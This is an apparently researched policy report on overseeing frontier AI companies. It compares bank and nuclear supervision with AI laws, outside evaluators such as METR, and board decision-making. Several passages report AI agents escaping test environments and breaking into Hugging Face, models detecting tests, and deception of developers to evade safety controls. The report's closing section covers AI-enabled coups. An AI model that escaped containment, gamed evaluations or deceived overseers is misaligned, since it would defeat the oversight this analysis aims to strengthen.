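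The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity. The company later paid $28 million to settle a criminal investigation and accepted that employees had given the NRC false information. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* made 51 recommendations to the agency, whose managers endorsed all but two.

Before the discovery, NRC staff thought they needed a strong case to close the plant, but afterwards FirstEnergy had to justify reopening it. The regulator had much the same legal powers in both periods, but it used them far more effectively when delay cost the company money. SVB never faced a comparable deadline and could carry on as before while its supervisors drafted and discussed.

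### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

The worst accident at an American nuclear plant happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a valve stuck open and part of the reactor's fuel melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier. Operators there recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, partly to share such lessons. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches crews at work, interviews employees and compares the plant with the best in the industry. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. In January 2026, INPO had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry,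 according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the institute's first years, Joseph Rees traces its influence to the companies' shared fear that another accident could end nuclear power in the United States. That fear gave them a reason to criticise careless operators. INPO told chief executives how their plants compared at meetings with the heads of other companies, which made a bad score personally embarrassing.

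The operators also share financial losses. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), one insurer that the operators own together provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear plants. It uses INPO's scores when it sets premiums. Under the NRC's *Part 140* liability rules, every operator also owes a deferred payment if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. The maximum payment is more than $150 million per reactor.

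In early 1988, INPO told the board of Peach Bottom's owner that the company's plan to fix the nuclear plant was inadequate, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's private criticism carried more weight because the NRC had already closed the plant and the company needed the regulator's permission to restart it.

There are good reasons to be wary of this arrangement. INPO's board consisted of 14 chief executives and presidents of the companies it inspects, according to INPO's own description in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO keeps its scores secret, arguing that staff speak more freely in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is too lenient. Its visits also failed to stop the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

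### Did the new system make reactors safer?

American nuclear plants have performed much better since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no commercial reactor in the country has melted down since. By the industry's count, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year in the 2000s. Over the same period, the plants' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible to about 90%. Reliability and safety are different, but both depend on good maintenance and well-trained staff.

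The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. The country has had roughly 100 reactors for most of this time, or about 4,500 reactor-years in total. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of seeing none would have been about 64%. At five times that risk, it would still have been about 10%.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, at the same time as the companies began inspecting one another. Operators gained experience with reactors that had been new in 1980, and some of the worst plants closed. From the late 1990s, many states let electricity companies compete, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that this change and the consolidation of plants under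 fewer owners were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not worsen at plants sold to independent companies and improved on some measures.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, because it worked directly on training and on learning from other plants, and serious shortcomings in both contributed to Three Mile Island. But nobody can say how much credit it deserves, because no comparable group of American plants went without INPO.

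### What carries over to AI

The strongest lesson concerns the burden of proof. Supervisors of SVB, and of Davis-Besse before 2002, had worrying evidence but wanted more before they interrupted a business that seemed to be doing well. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for regulating the most advanced AI, describes requiring developers to get official approval as a particularly promising approach. The company would have to show that a model is safe enough, so a hesitant regulator would delay a release rather than allow it by default.

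Requiring approval also has drawbacks. Only two reactors whose construction began after 1979 have entered service in the United States. Weak demand and high building costs explain much of this, but slow and changing regulation contributed, and the country burned more coal and gas as a result. An AI regulator could likewise refuse too much if nobody blames it for lost benefits. Large developers could also afford an expensive approval process more easily than new competitors could.

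To run an approval system, supervisors need something to measure. This is easier for banks and reactors, because accountants broadly agree on what capital is and engineers on how to measure a leak. Researchers have many tests of what AI models can do, but they agree much less on which results make a model too dangerous to release. Defenders of AI regulation can reply that banking and nuclear power also had to develop their measurements, and that supervisors can demand better ones as they learn.

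Agreed measurements would not be enough, though. SVB met its targets partly by changing its assumptions, and Davis-Besse's leak stayed within a numerical limit while acid destroyed the reactor's lid. Publishing the tests could also weaken them. Mondaq's *Vice Chair Bowman Talks Tailoring* reports that the Fed has become more open about its stress-test models and scenarios, which helps banks plan but also helps them prepare for that particular test. AI developers could prepare for published tests in the same way, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Inspectors would need some unannounced tests of their own and access to the company's records.

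AI supervisors also have few past failures to learn from. Reactor inspectors have decades of reports about broken valves and cracked pipes. AI has had far fewer serious accidents, and a new model may fail in a way that no earlier one did, so it is more important to collect reports of near misses. If each developer had to report cases in which agents escaped a test environment, the others could check for the same weakness before an agent broke into another company. Davis-Besse shows that such reports may not be enough, because the industry knew of two earlier cases of corrosion and still misjudged the danger.

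AI also changes much faster than a reactor, which can run for decades with the same basic design. Silicon Valley Bank is a closer comparison because it roughly tripled in size in two years. Its supervisors were still building a new team after it had outgrown the old one, and they then took nine months to lower its rating. An AI company could release several models in that time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor national rules, but notes that the equivalent for nuclear energy took decades to build.

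The speed of AI development is a much weaker argument against inspectors than against detailed rules, which can be out of date before they take effect. An inspector based at OpenAI with authority to pause a test could have responded to the first escapes there in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had that kind of access and still did not recognise what they saw.

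Expertise may therefore be the hardest condition to meet. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that regulators know too little about advanced AI to write detailed rules. It suggests starting with broad principles and letting developers work out safe practices under close supervision. This would use the companies' knowledge, but it would also let them shape the standards regulators hold them to. SVB's examiners had wide discretion and mostly used it to give the bank more time. Governments would also struggle to hire inspectors, since AI researchers can earn far more at the companies they would inspect. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so a few dozen very good inspectors could cover them.

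Peer review could supply some of this expertise, as it does at INPO, which borrows staff from nuclear companies. In 1979 those companies mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they could show one another their mistakes with little commercial risk. Oil companies guard their technology from competitors, and the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw this as an obstacle to copying INPO in their industry. AI developers compete even more directly, and an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI could learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

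AI companies also have less reason to see themselves as hostages of one another. A disaster at one could bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller accident may just send customers to a competitor. California, for example, sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A law could partly make up for this by making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe at any one of them. Each would have a financial reason to ask how carefully the others test their models, and an insurer could charge more to those that refused to let anyone inspect their testing.

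## Auditors, evaluators and regulators outside the AI labs

Government inspectors can enter an American bank or nuclear plant without the company's permission, but outsiders mostly see what OpenAI and Anthropic agree to show them. State laws allow fines against a developer that breaks its own published safety rules, but only the European Commission has express power to take a dangerous model off the market, and only in the European Union (EU).

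### What the law requires

| Law | In force | What officials can learn | Maximum fine | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
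| The EU's AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Risk reports, internal documents and, on demand, the model itself | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law does not require an outside audit. Developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

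Because SB 53 holds companies to rules they write themselves, they can reduce their legal exposure by writing narrower ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and to work with outsiders on testing. The new framework omits the first commitment and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also largely covers models already available to customers, so it probably would not have covered the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

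Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main safety policy, and that the weaker one has no binding rules on internal use of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Dario Amodei defended the weaker framework as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that risks a fine for every promise will make fewer promises, but California can then enforce only the weaker document.

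California's fines are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5 million an hour in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 12 minutes of revenue. The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion up to $1.2 billion.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count, if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a similar event might not have to be reported.

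A less noticed part of SB 53 does more for boards by requiring large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors a source of bad news that does not depend on the chief executive. But three months can be a long wait. At OpenAI, the attack came only about eight weeks after the agents' first suspicious messages.

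New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. It also creates an office that will oversee AI developers, and places it in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. The office will publish annual reports, so New York may build some of the expertise that other regulators lack.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm that spreads well beyond the company, to test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act but has to show compliance another way.

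Unlike the American laws, the code deals directly with boards. Signatories agree to make a particular body, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and to give the board or another independent body assurance that the safety process works. They also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work.

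Companies choose these evaluators, but the Commission can appoint its own experts to examine a model and can require the developer to restrict or recall it. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before officials acted.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

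- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with Trump's June order for a voluntary system in which the government would examine advanced models before release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, whose reports go to its board. None of the four layers includes publishing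 these reports.

On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is due to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

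Awkwardly, the deadline for the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be auditing their own work.

"Independent" will also mean different things at different companies. No founder or executive sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so OpenAI may need a second committee at the company to meet the accord's terms. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, a committee could be independent of other managers but hardly of Musk, because he controls the vote.

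### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Its reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of what an outside evaluator can add.

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For an October 2025 review, METR read an unredacted report and a draft internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees. In May, METR (2026) agreed with a later report's conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate.

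Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different danger in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. They examined the risk that Anthropic's models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that the models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued from eight claims that this risk was low. Some concern the models' abilities, for example that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern their aims, for example that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The rest include claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

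Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

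METR could consistently agree with the report's conclusion and criticise its evidence, because a model that can do little damage is fairly safe even if nobody understands its aims. But this reason for confidence will not last. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, and each improvement makes the case for low risk depend more on the safeguards and alignment training that METR found unconvincing. For directors, that criticism is therefore more important than METR's agreement that the risk is low.

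On 5 November METR published a second review, this time with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had recently updated that threshold and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it, so without METR the board might have heard only management's answer.

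An accompanying study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said could have helped competitors.

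The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week pilot, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Information that management did not select

The October review was less independent than it looks, because METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had chosen the evidence in it. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

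Even so, the review could help a board by suggesting questions that part-time directors might not have thought of themselves. Members of Anthropic's safety committee could ask to see the withheld examples, and could ask management which planned model would be so capable that METR's main reason would no longer hold.

An evaluator is more useful when it can search a company's records itself, because managers then don't decide what it reads. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An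 engineer who noticed something worrying could therefore tell METR without going through several levels of management.

| Outside evaluators | Access | Who chooses them | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to an employee's | Anthropic | Their findings, without approval but with limited redactions |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More than the lower tier gets | Anthropic | Their findings, without approval |
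| Anthropic's lower tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic | Only what Anthropic permits |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Up to each company | Each company | Up to each company |

None of these evaluators can stop a test or a release. Their influence depends on who reads their findings and what those readers can do. METR can say publicly that Anthropic has removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified, so Anthropic's trustees would know when to ask for the full version. The researchers at OpenAI gave the company a 61-page report but could not independently disclose what the company redacted from the public summary. OpenAI's safety committee would have to obtain the full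 report to learn much.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It still depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. The announcement also names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic are business partners in helping other companies adopt Claude, so Accenture's independence is harder to defend than METR's.

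Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without approval, which answers part of the criticism. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

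The ties extend to OpenAI's board. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano of OpenAI's safety committee, as Mother Jones notes. American rules would normally bar accountants from auditing a company if their spouse sat on its board. No evidence suggests that the marriage has affected a review, and METR could address the tie by keeping Cotra out of its work on OpenAI. The field is so small, though, that strict rules on personal ties could exclude many of the people who know how to do the job.

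A simpler remedy would be to copy the rules for appointing financial auditors. Since 2002, American law has made a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the financial auditor. Anthropic's financial auditors therefore have more protection from its managers than its safety evaluators do. Anthropic could give its trustees the sole power to appoint and dismiss METR, and OpenAI could give that power to its safety committee. Neither company would need a new law or have to share its secrets with anyone else.

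A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

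A shared fund for AI evaluators could work in much the same way, with every large developer paying in and an independent body assigning the evaluators. But rechecking an AI evaluator's work would be much harder. A second auditor can remeasure a chimney's smoke, whereas Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can debate it. Companies' secrecy about training methods limits how much evidence they will publish.

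Governments could also carry out assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It comments on a proposed federal framework that would require the government's AI testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so understaffing at the centre would not delay releases.

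Amodei has argued since June 2026 that the government should have the power to block releases. If it did, an evaluator who found a serious danger could report it to officials able to stop the release. For now, METR's staff at Anthropic would have to convince the company's directors or hope that publishing the finding changed the directors' minds.

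## How the number of deciders and their incentives change a decision

Outside evaluators can give directors better evidence, but a few people still have to decide what to do with it. How well they decide depends partly on how many of them there are, but more on whether they make different mistakes and what each stands to lose.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic theory, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. It assumes that all members are equally likely to be right, and that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Adding members makes the majority more reliable if each member is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. In the first case, a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

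Suppose five directors vote on whether a model is safe to release, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%, because there are ten ways to pick the three. The chance that exactly four are right is 36%, and the chance that all five are right is 17%. Adding these chances together, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

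| Five directors | Each is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| They judge independently | 70% | 84% |
| They are always right or wrong together | 70% | 70% |
| They share a briefing that is sometimes misleading | 70% | 79% |
| They judge independently but usually badly | 40% | 32% |

Directors who all rely on one briefing from management can come close to the case in the second row. If the briefing leaves out a failed test, they will probably all make the same mistake, and voting cannot correct it.

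The third row is a milder case, in which one briefing in six is misleading. Each director judges correctly 80% of the time after a sound briefing and 20% after a misleading one, which still averages 70% overall. A majority of five directors is right 79% of the time, and even a majority of a thousand could not exceed 83%, the share of briefings that are sound. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts". Secret ballots would not help, because all the directors receive the same misleading briefing even if nobody knows how the others voted. A second source of information would help more than extra directors.

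A dominant member also reduces the number of independent votes. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) cites an estimate that Arthur Burns, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1970s, had about as much weight in setting interest rates as the rest of its committee combined. A board of nine that defers to its chief executive may have only one or two independent votes.

### Evidence on group size and independence

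Experiments suggest that groups decide better than individuals, but that a few people provide most of the benefit. Blinder and Morgan asked 252 students at Berkeley to set interest rates for a simulated economy. The economy changed at an unpredictable moment, and the players had to notice the change among random fluctuations and respond. Each student played alone and then in a group of four or eight. Groups averaged 86.6 points out of 100, against 81.1 for individuals, and needed no more data than individuals did before acting.

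Groups of eight scored only 1.3 points higher than groups of four after Blinder and Morgan adjusted for the players' ability. In about half the sessions, the student with the best individual score led the group, broke ties and earned double, but this made no measurable difference. *Committees versus individuals*, a similar experiment with groups of five at the London School of Economics, also found that groups did better than individuals, partly because members could share information and see one another's votes.

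The students had advantages that directors lack. They all saw the same figures, soon learned how well they had done, and earned more when the group did well. On a real board, one director may know something important that the others don't. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the groups spent far more time discussing what everyone already knew than what only one member knew. They also shared less when their members differed from one another and so had the most to learn.

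A review of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when key facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

A chair may help a group decide correctly by framing the question as one with a factual answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery, with the crucial clues divided among them, and met to discuss it. Of the groups told that they had enough evidence to identify the killer, 67% succeeded, compared with 35% of the groups that believed the evidence was insufficient. A safety committee might therefore do better to start by asking whether a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network, which is a factual question, rather than whether the model is acceptable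 overall.

Research on real boards is harder to interpret, because companies usually choose the size of their own boards. German law offers a way around this problem because it sets a minimum size for the supervisory boards that appoint and oversee managers at large companies. The minimum is 12 members, rising to 16 once a company has more than 10,000 employees in Germany. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compares companies just below and just above that threshold. Annual profit as a percentage of assets was 2 to 3 percentage points lower at the companies above it, and their market value was also lower relative to their assets. The main sample had only 67 companies, but profits also fell at affected companies after the law took effect in 1976.

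Most earlier studies also found that companies with larger boards did worse, according to Jenter and colleagues. But *Number of Directors and Financial Performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1999) combined 131 samples and found that companies with larger boards tended to do better. The German study provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it compares boards of 12 and 16, so it provides little evidence on whether an AI company should have five directors or nine.

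Board size may also affect how bold decisions are. *Board size and the variability of corporate performance* (Cheng, 2008) found that companies with larger boards had steadier results and made fewer acquisitions. Cheng suggests that larger boards need more compromises to reach agreement, so their decisions are less extreme. A large board at an AI company may be less likely to gamble on a dangerous model, but also less likely to take the drastic step of stopping one.

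The evidence on independent directors is just as mixed. *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions* (Solarino and Boyd, 2022) combined 86 articles from 40 countries, with 474,349 observations. The correlation between board independence and company financial performance was −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Corporate boards and firm performance*, which combined 148 studies from 31 countries, found that board independence and board size both had positive effects on performance.

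As with the Danish foundations, profit is a poor measure of how well a board protects the public. *The effect of the size of the board of directors*, which draws on 80 articles and more than 80,000 companies, uses a closer measure, social performance, and finds that it tends to be better at companies with larger and more independent boards. But a company that already cares about its effects on society may be more willing to appoint outsiders, so this does not prove that the outsiders caused the better performance.

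### Why owners undervalue a catastrophe

A board can judge a risk accurately and still accept too much of it if the owners it serves would bear only part of the harm. Stockholders have limited liability, so if a company causes more damage than it can pay for, they lose only the value of their shares. If a release has probability p of causing a disaster with harm H, society's expected loss is p × H. The owners' expected loss is only about p × min(H, E), where E is the value of the company and min(H, E) is the smaller of H and E.

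Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The company expects to earn $30 billion from the release, and its customers would get another $20 billion of benefit.

| | Owners | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss | 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion | 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion |
| Balance | Gain of $20 billion | Loss of $50 billion |

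The owners would want to release the model, although society would be much better off without it. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the owners' expected loss would equal society's unless the harm exceeded the company's value. Disasters that large are the ones that most worried the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

If a developer were worth only $10 billion, its owners' expected loss from the same model would be $100 million, so a struggling company has even less reason to be careful. The owners' expected loss also shrinks if victims can't prove that the model caused the harm. If courts made the $1 trillion company pay only half the time, and it otherwise kept its value, its owners' expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion.

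The formula leaves out some reasons for owners to be careful. A pension fund that owns part of an AI company also owns shares in hundreds of others, which a $10 trillion disaster would damage. Founders and their families would face the same dangers as everyone else. But even a very rich founder would bear only a tiny fraction of the total harm, while keeping a large fraction of the profit.

### What changes for a trustee without shares

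A trustee without shares gets none of the $30 billion, so he or she has no financial reason to approve the release. This removes the owners' bias but doesn't give the trustee society's incentives, because the trustee doesn't bear the $100 billion loss either.

A trustee who cared only about reputation might well also delay a model that is worth releasing. Suppose the model had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing the same disaster. Society's expected loss would be $10 million, against benefits of $50 billion. But the trustee would get little credit for approving the model and terrible blame if it went wrong.

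Fear of removal has the opposite effect. Suppose being blamed for a disaster would be ten times as bad for a trustee as losing the position. Approving the original model carries a 1% chance of that blame, which is as bad for the trustee as a 10% chance of removal. If blocking the model carries more than a 10% chance of removal, a self-interested trustee will approve it, even though the expected loss to society is $50 billion.

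This trustee considers the size of the harm only as far as it affects the blame they would receive. Trustees therefore have to rely on conscience to give the harm its full weight. They are more likely to do so when their own wealth doesn't depend on the decision, which is the best argument for barring them from owning shares.

Longer terms could reduce the fear of removal. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve for eight years and cannot be reappointed, so they have no reason to decide with reappointment in mind. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and depend on one another for reappointment. Publishing the reasons for important decisions, even a few years later, would let trustees earn some credit for approving good models as well as for stopping bad ones.

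### Blocking, acting and credible threats

A mission body can block a company's proposal or make the company do something else. Blocking is usually easier, because a committee can withhold an approval the company needs, whereas a board that dismisses the chief executive has to find a successor and persuade the staff to stay. German supervisory boards can do both, because they appoint the managers and can require them to get the board's consent for transactions such as mergers. They can also examine any company document.

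A veto can block safe releases as well as dangerous ones. Suppose two bodies must both approve a release, and each independently judges correctly 70% of the time. They would both approve a dangerous model only 9% of the time, but a safe one only 49% of the time. If they relied on the same test results, the second approval would add much less protection. A veto over releases also cannot make a company spend more on safety research.

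Dismissing a chief executive is harder still when the rules require more than a simple majority. At OpenAI, six of the company's eight outside directors have to agree. Suppose each of them independently has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the chief executive should go:

| Votes required | Chance of dismissal when it is right | Chance of dismissal when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five of eight | 81% | 6% |
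| Six of eight | 55% | 1% |

The stricter rule prevents some mistakes but greatly increases the chance of keeping a chief executive who should leave. It suits a company that fears instability more than bad leadership.

The threat of dismissal can influence a chief executive without anyone carrying it out, but only if it is credible. Game theorists test a threat by starting from the last step and asking whether the directors, once their warning had been ignored, would rather dismiss the chief executive or back down. If they would back down, the chief executive can safely ignore the warning.

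A board's decision on whether to dismiss a chief executive depends mostly on how much the dismissal would harm the company. Since the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023, every AI company's directors have known that they could lose most of the workforce. They can reduce the harm if, before acting, they find a successor who agrees to serve and gather evidence they can publish.

The threat of dismissal can work even if dismissal is not certain. If losing the job would be five times as bad for the chief executive as obeying the board, a 20% chance of dismissal is enough to make obeying worthwhile. But dismissal is out of proportion to most disagreements. Directors who want three more weeks of testing are very unlikely to remove a successful chief executive to get them, and the chief executive knows this. A veto over the release would be much more useful to them.

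A single director can also threaten to resign and explain why in public. This may be more credible than a threat of dismissal because the director can carry it out without anyone else's vote. However, the director can do so only once, and it leaves the board with one fewer cautious member.

### Why should a few unelected people decide?

Even a mission body with good judgement and enough power could face the objection that the public never chose it. An AI model could endanger people in every country, and none of them elected Anthropic's trustees or the directors of OpenAI's Foundation.

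Defenders of insulated experts can point to central banks. Politicians may want lower interest rates before an election even if inflation follows, so many countries let a committee of specialists set rates. AI companies face a similar temptation, since the profits from a new model arrive quickly while its dangers are uncertain and technical. Condorcet's theorem also gives some support to leaving decisions to a few experts. In a majority vote, three people who are each right 80% of the time do about as well as nine who are each right 70% of the time, and adding people who know less can make a group's decisions worse.

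But central bankers, unlike trustees, get their authority from elected officials. Congress sets the Federal Reserve's goals, the president nominates its governors and the Senate confirms them. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their companies' missions, and the people who protect those missions choose their own successors, so Ben Bernanke could join Anthropic's trust without the Senate approval he needed to chair the Federal Reserve.

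The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts even if some people do know better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, so the people they exclude can rightfully object to being ruled by them. This argument is especially strong for AI, where well-informed people disagree widely about the dangers. However, the usual alternative to a trust inside an AI company is control by founders or investors, whom the public did not elect either. Estlund's objection therefore supports public regulation of AI companies much more than abolishing their trusts.

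The objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. Experts have a good claim to estimate how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do, but no special claim to decide how much risk other people should accept in return for better software or medicines. Critics of jury theorems doubt that such questions have a correct answer, and if there isn't one, no group can be more likely than another to find it.

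The dispute becomes more urgent if AI lets small groups manage without other people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
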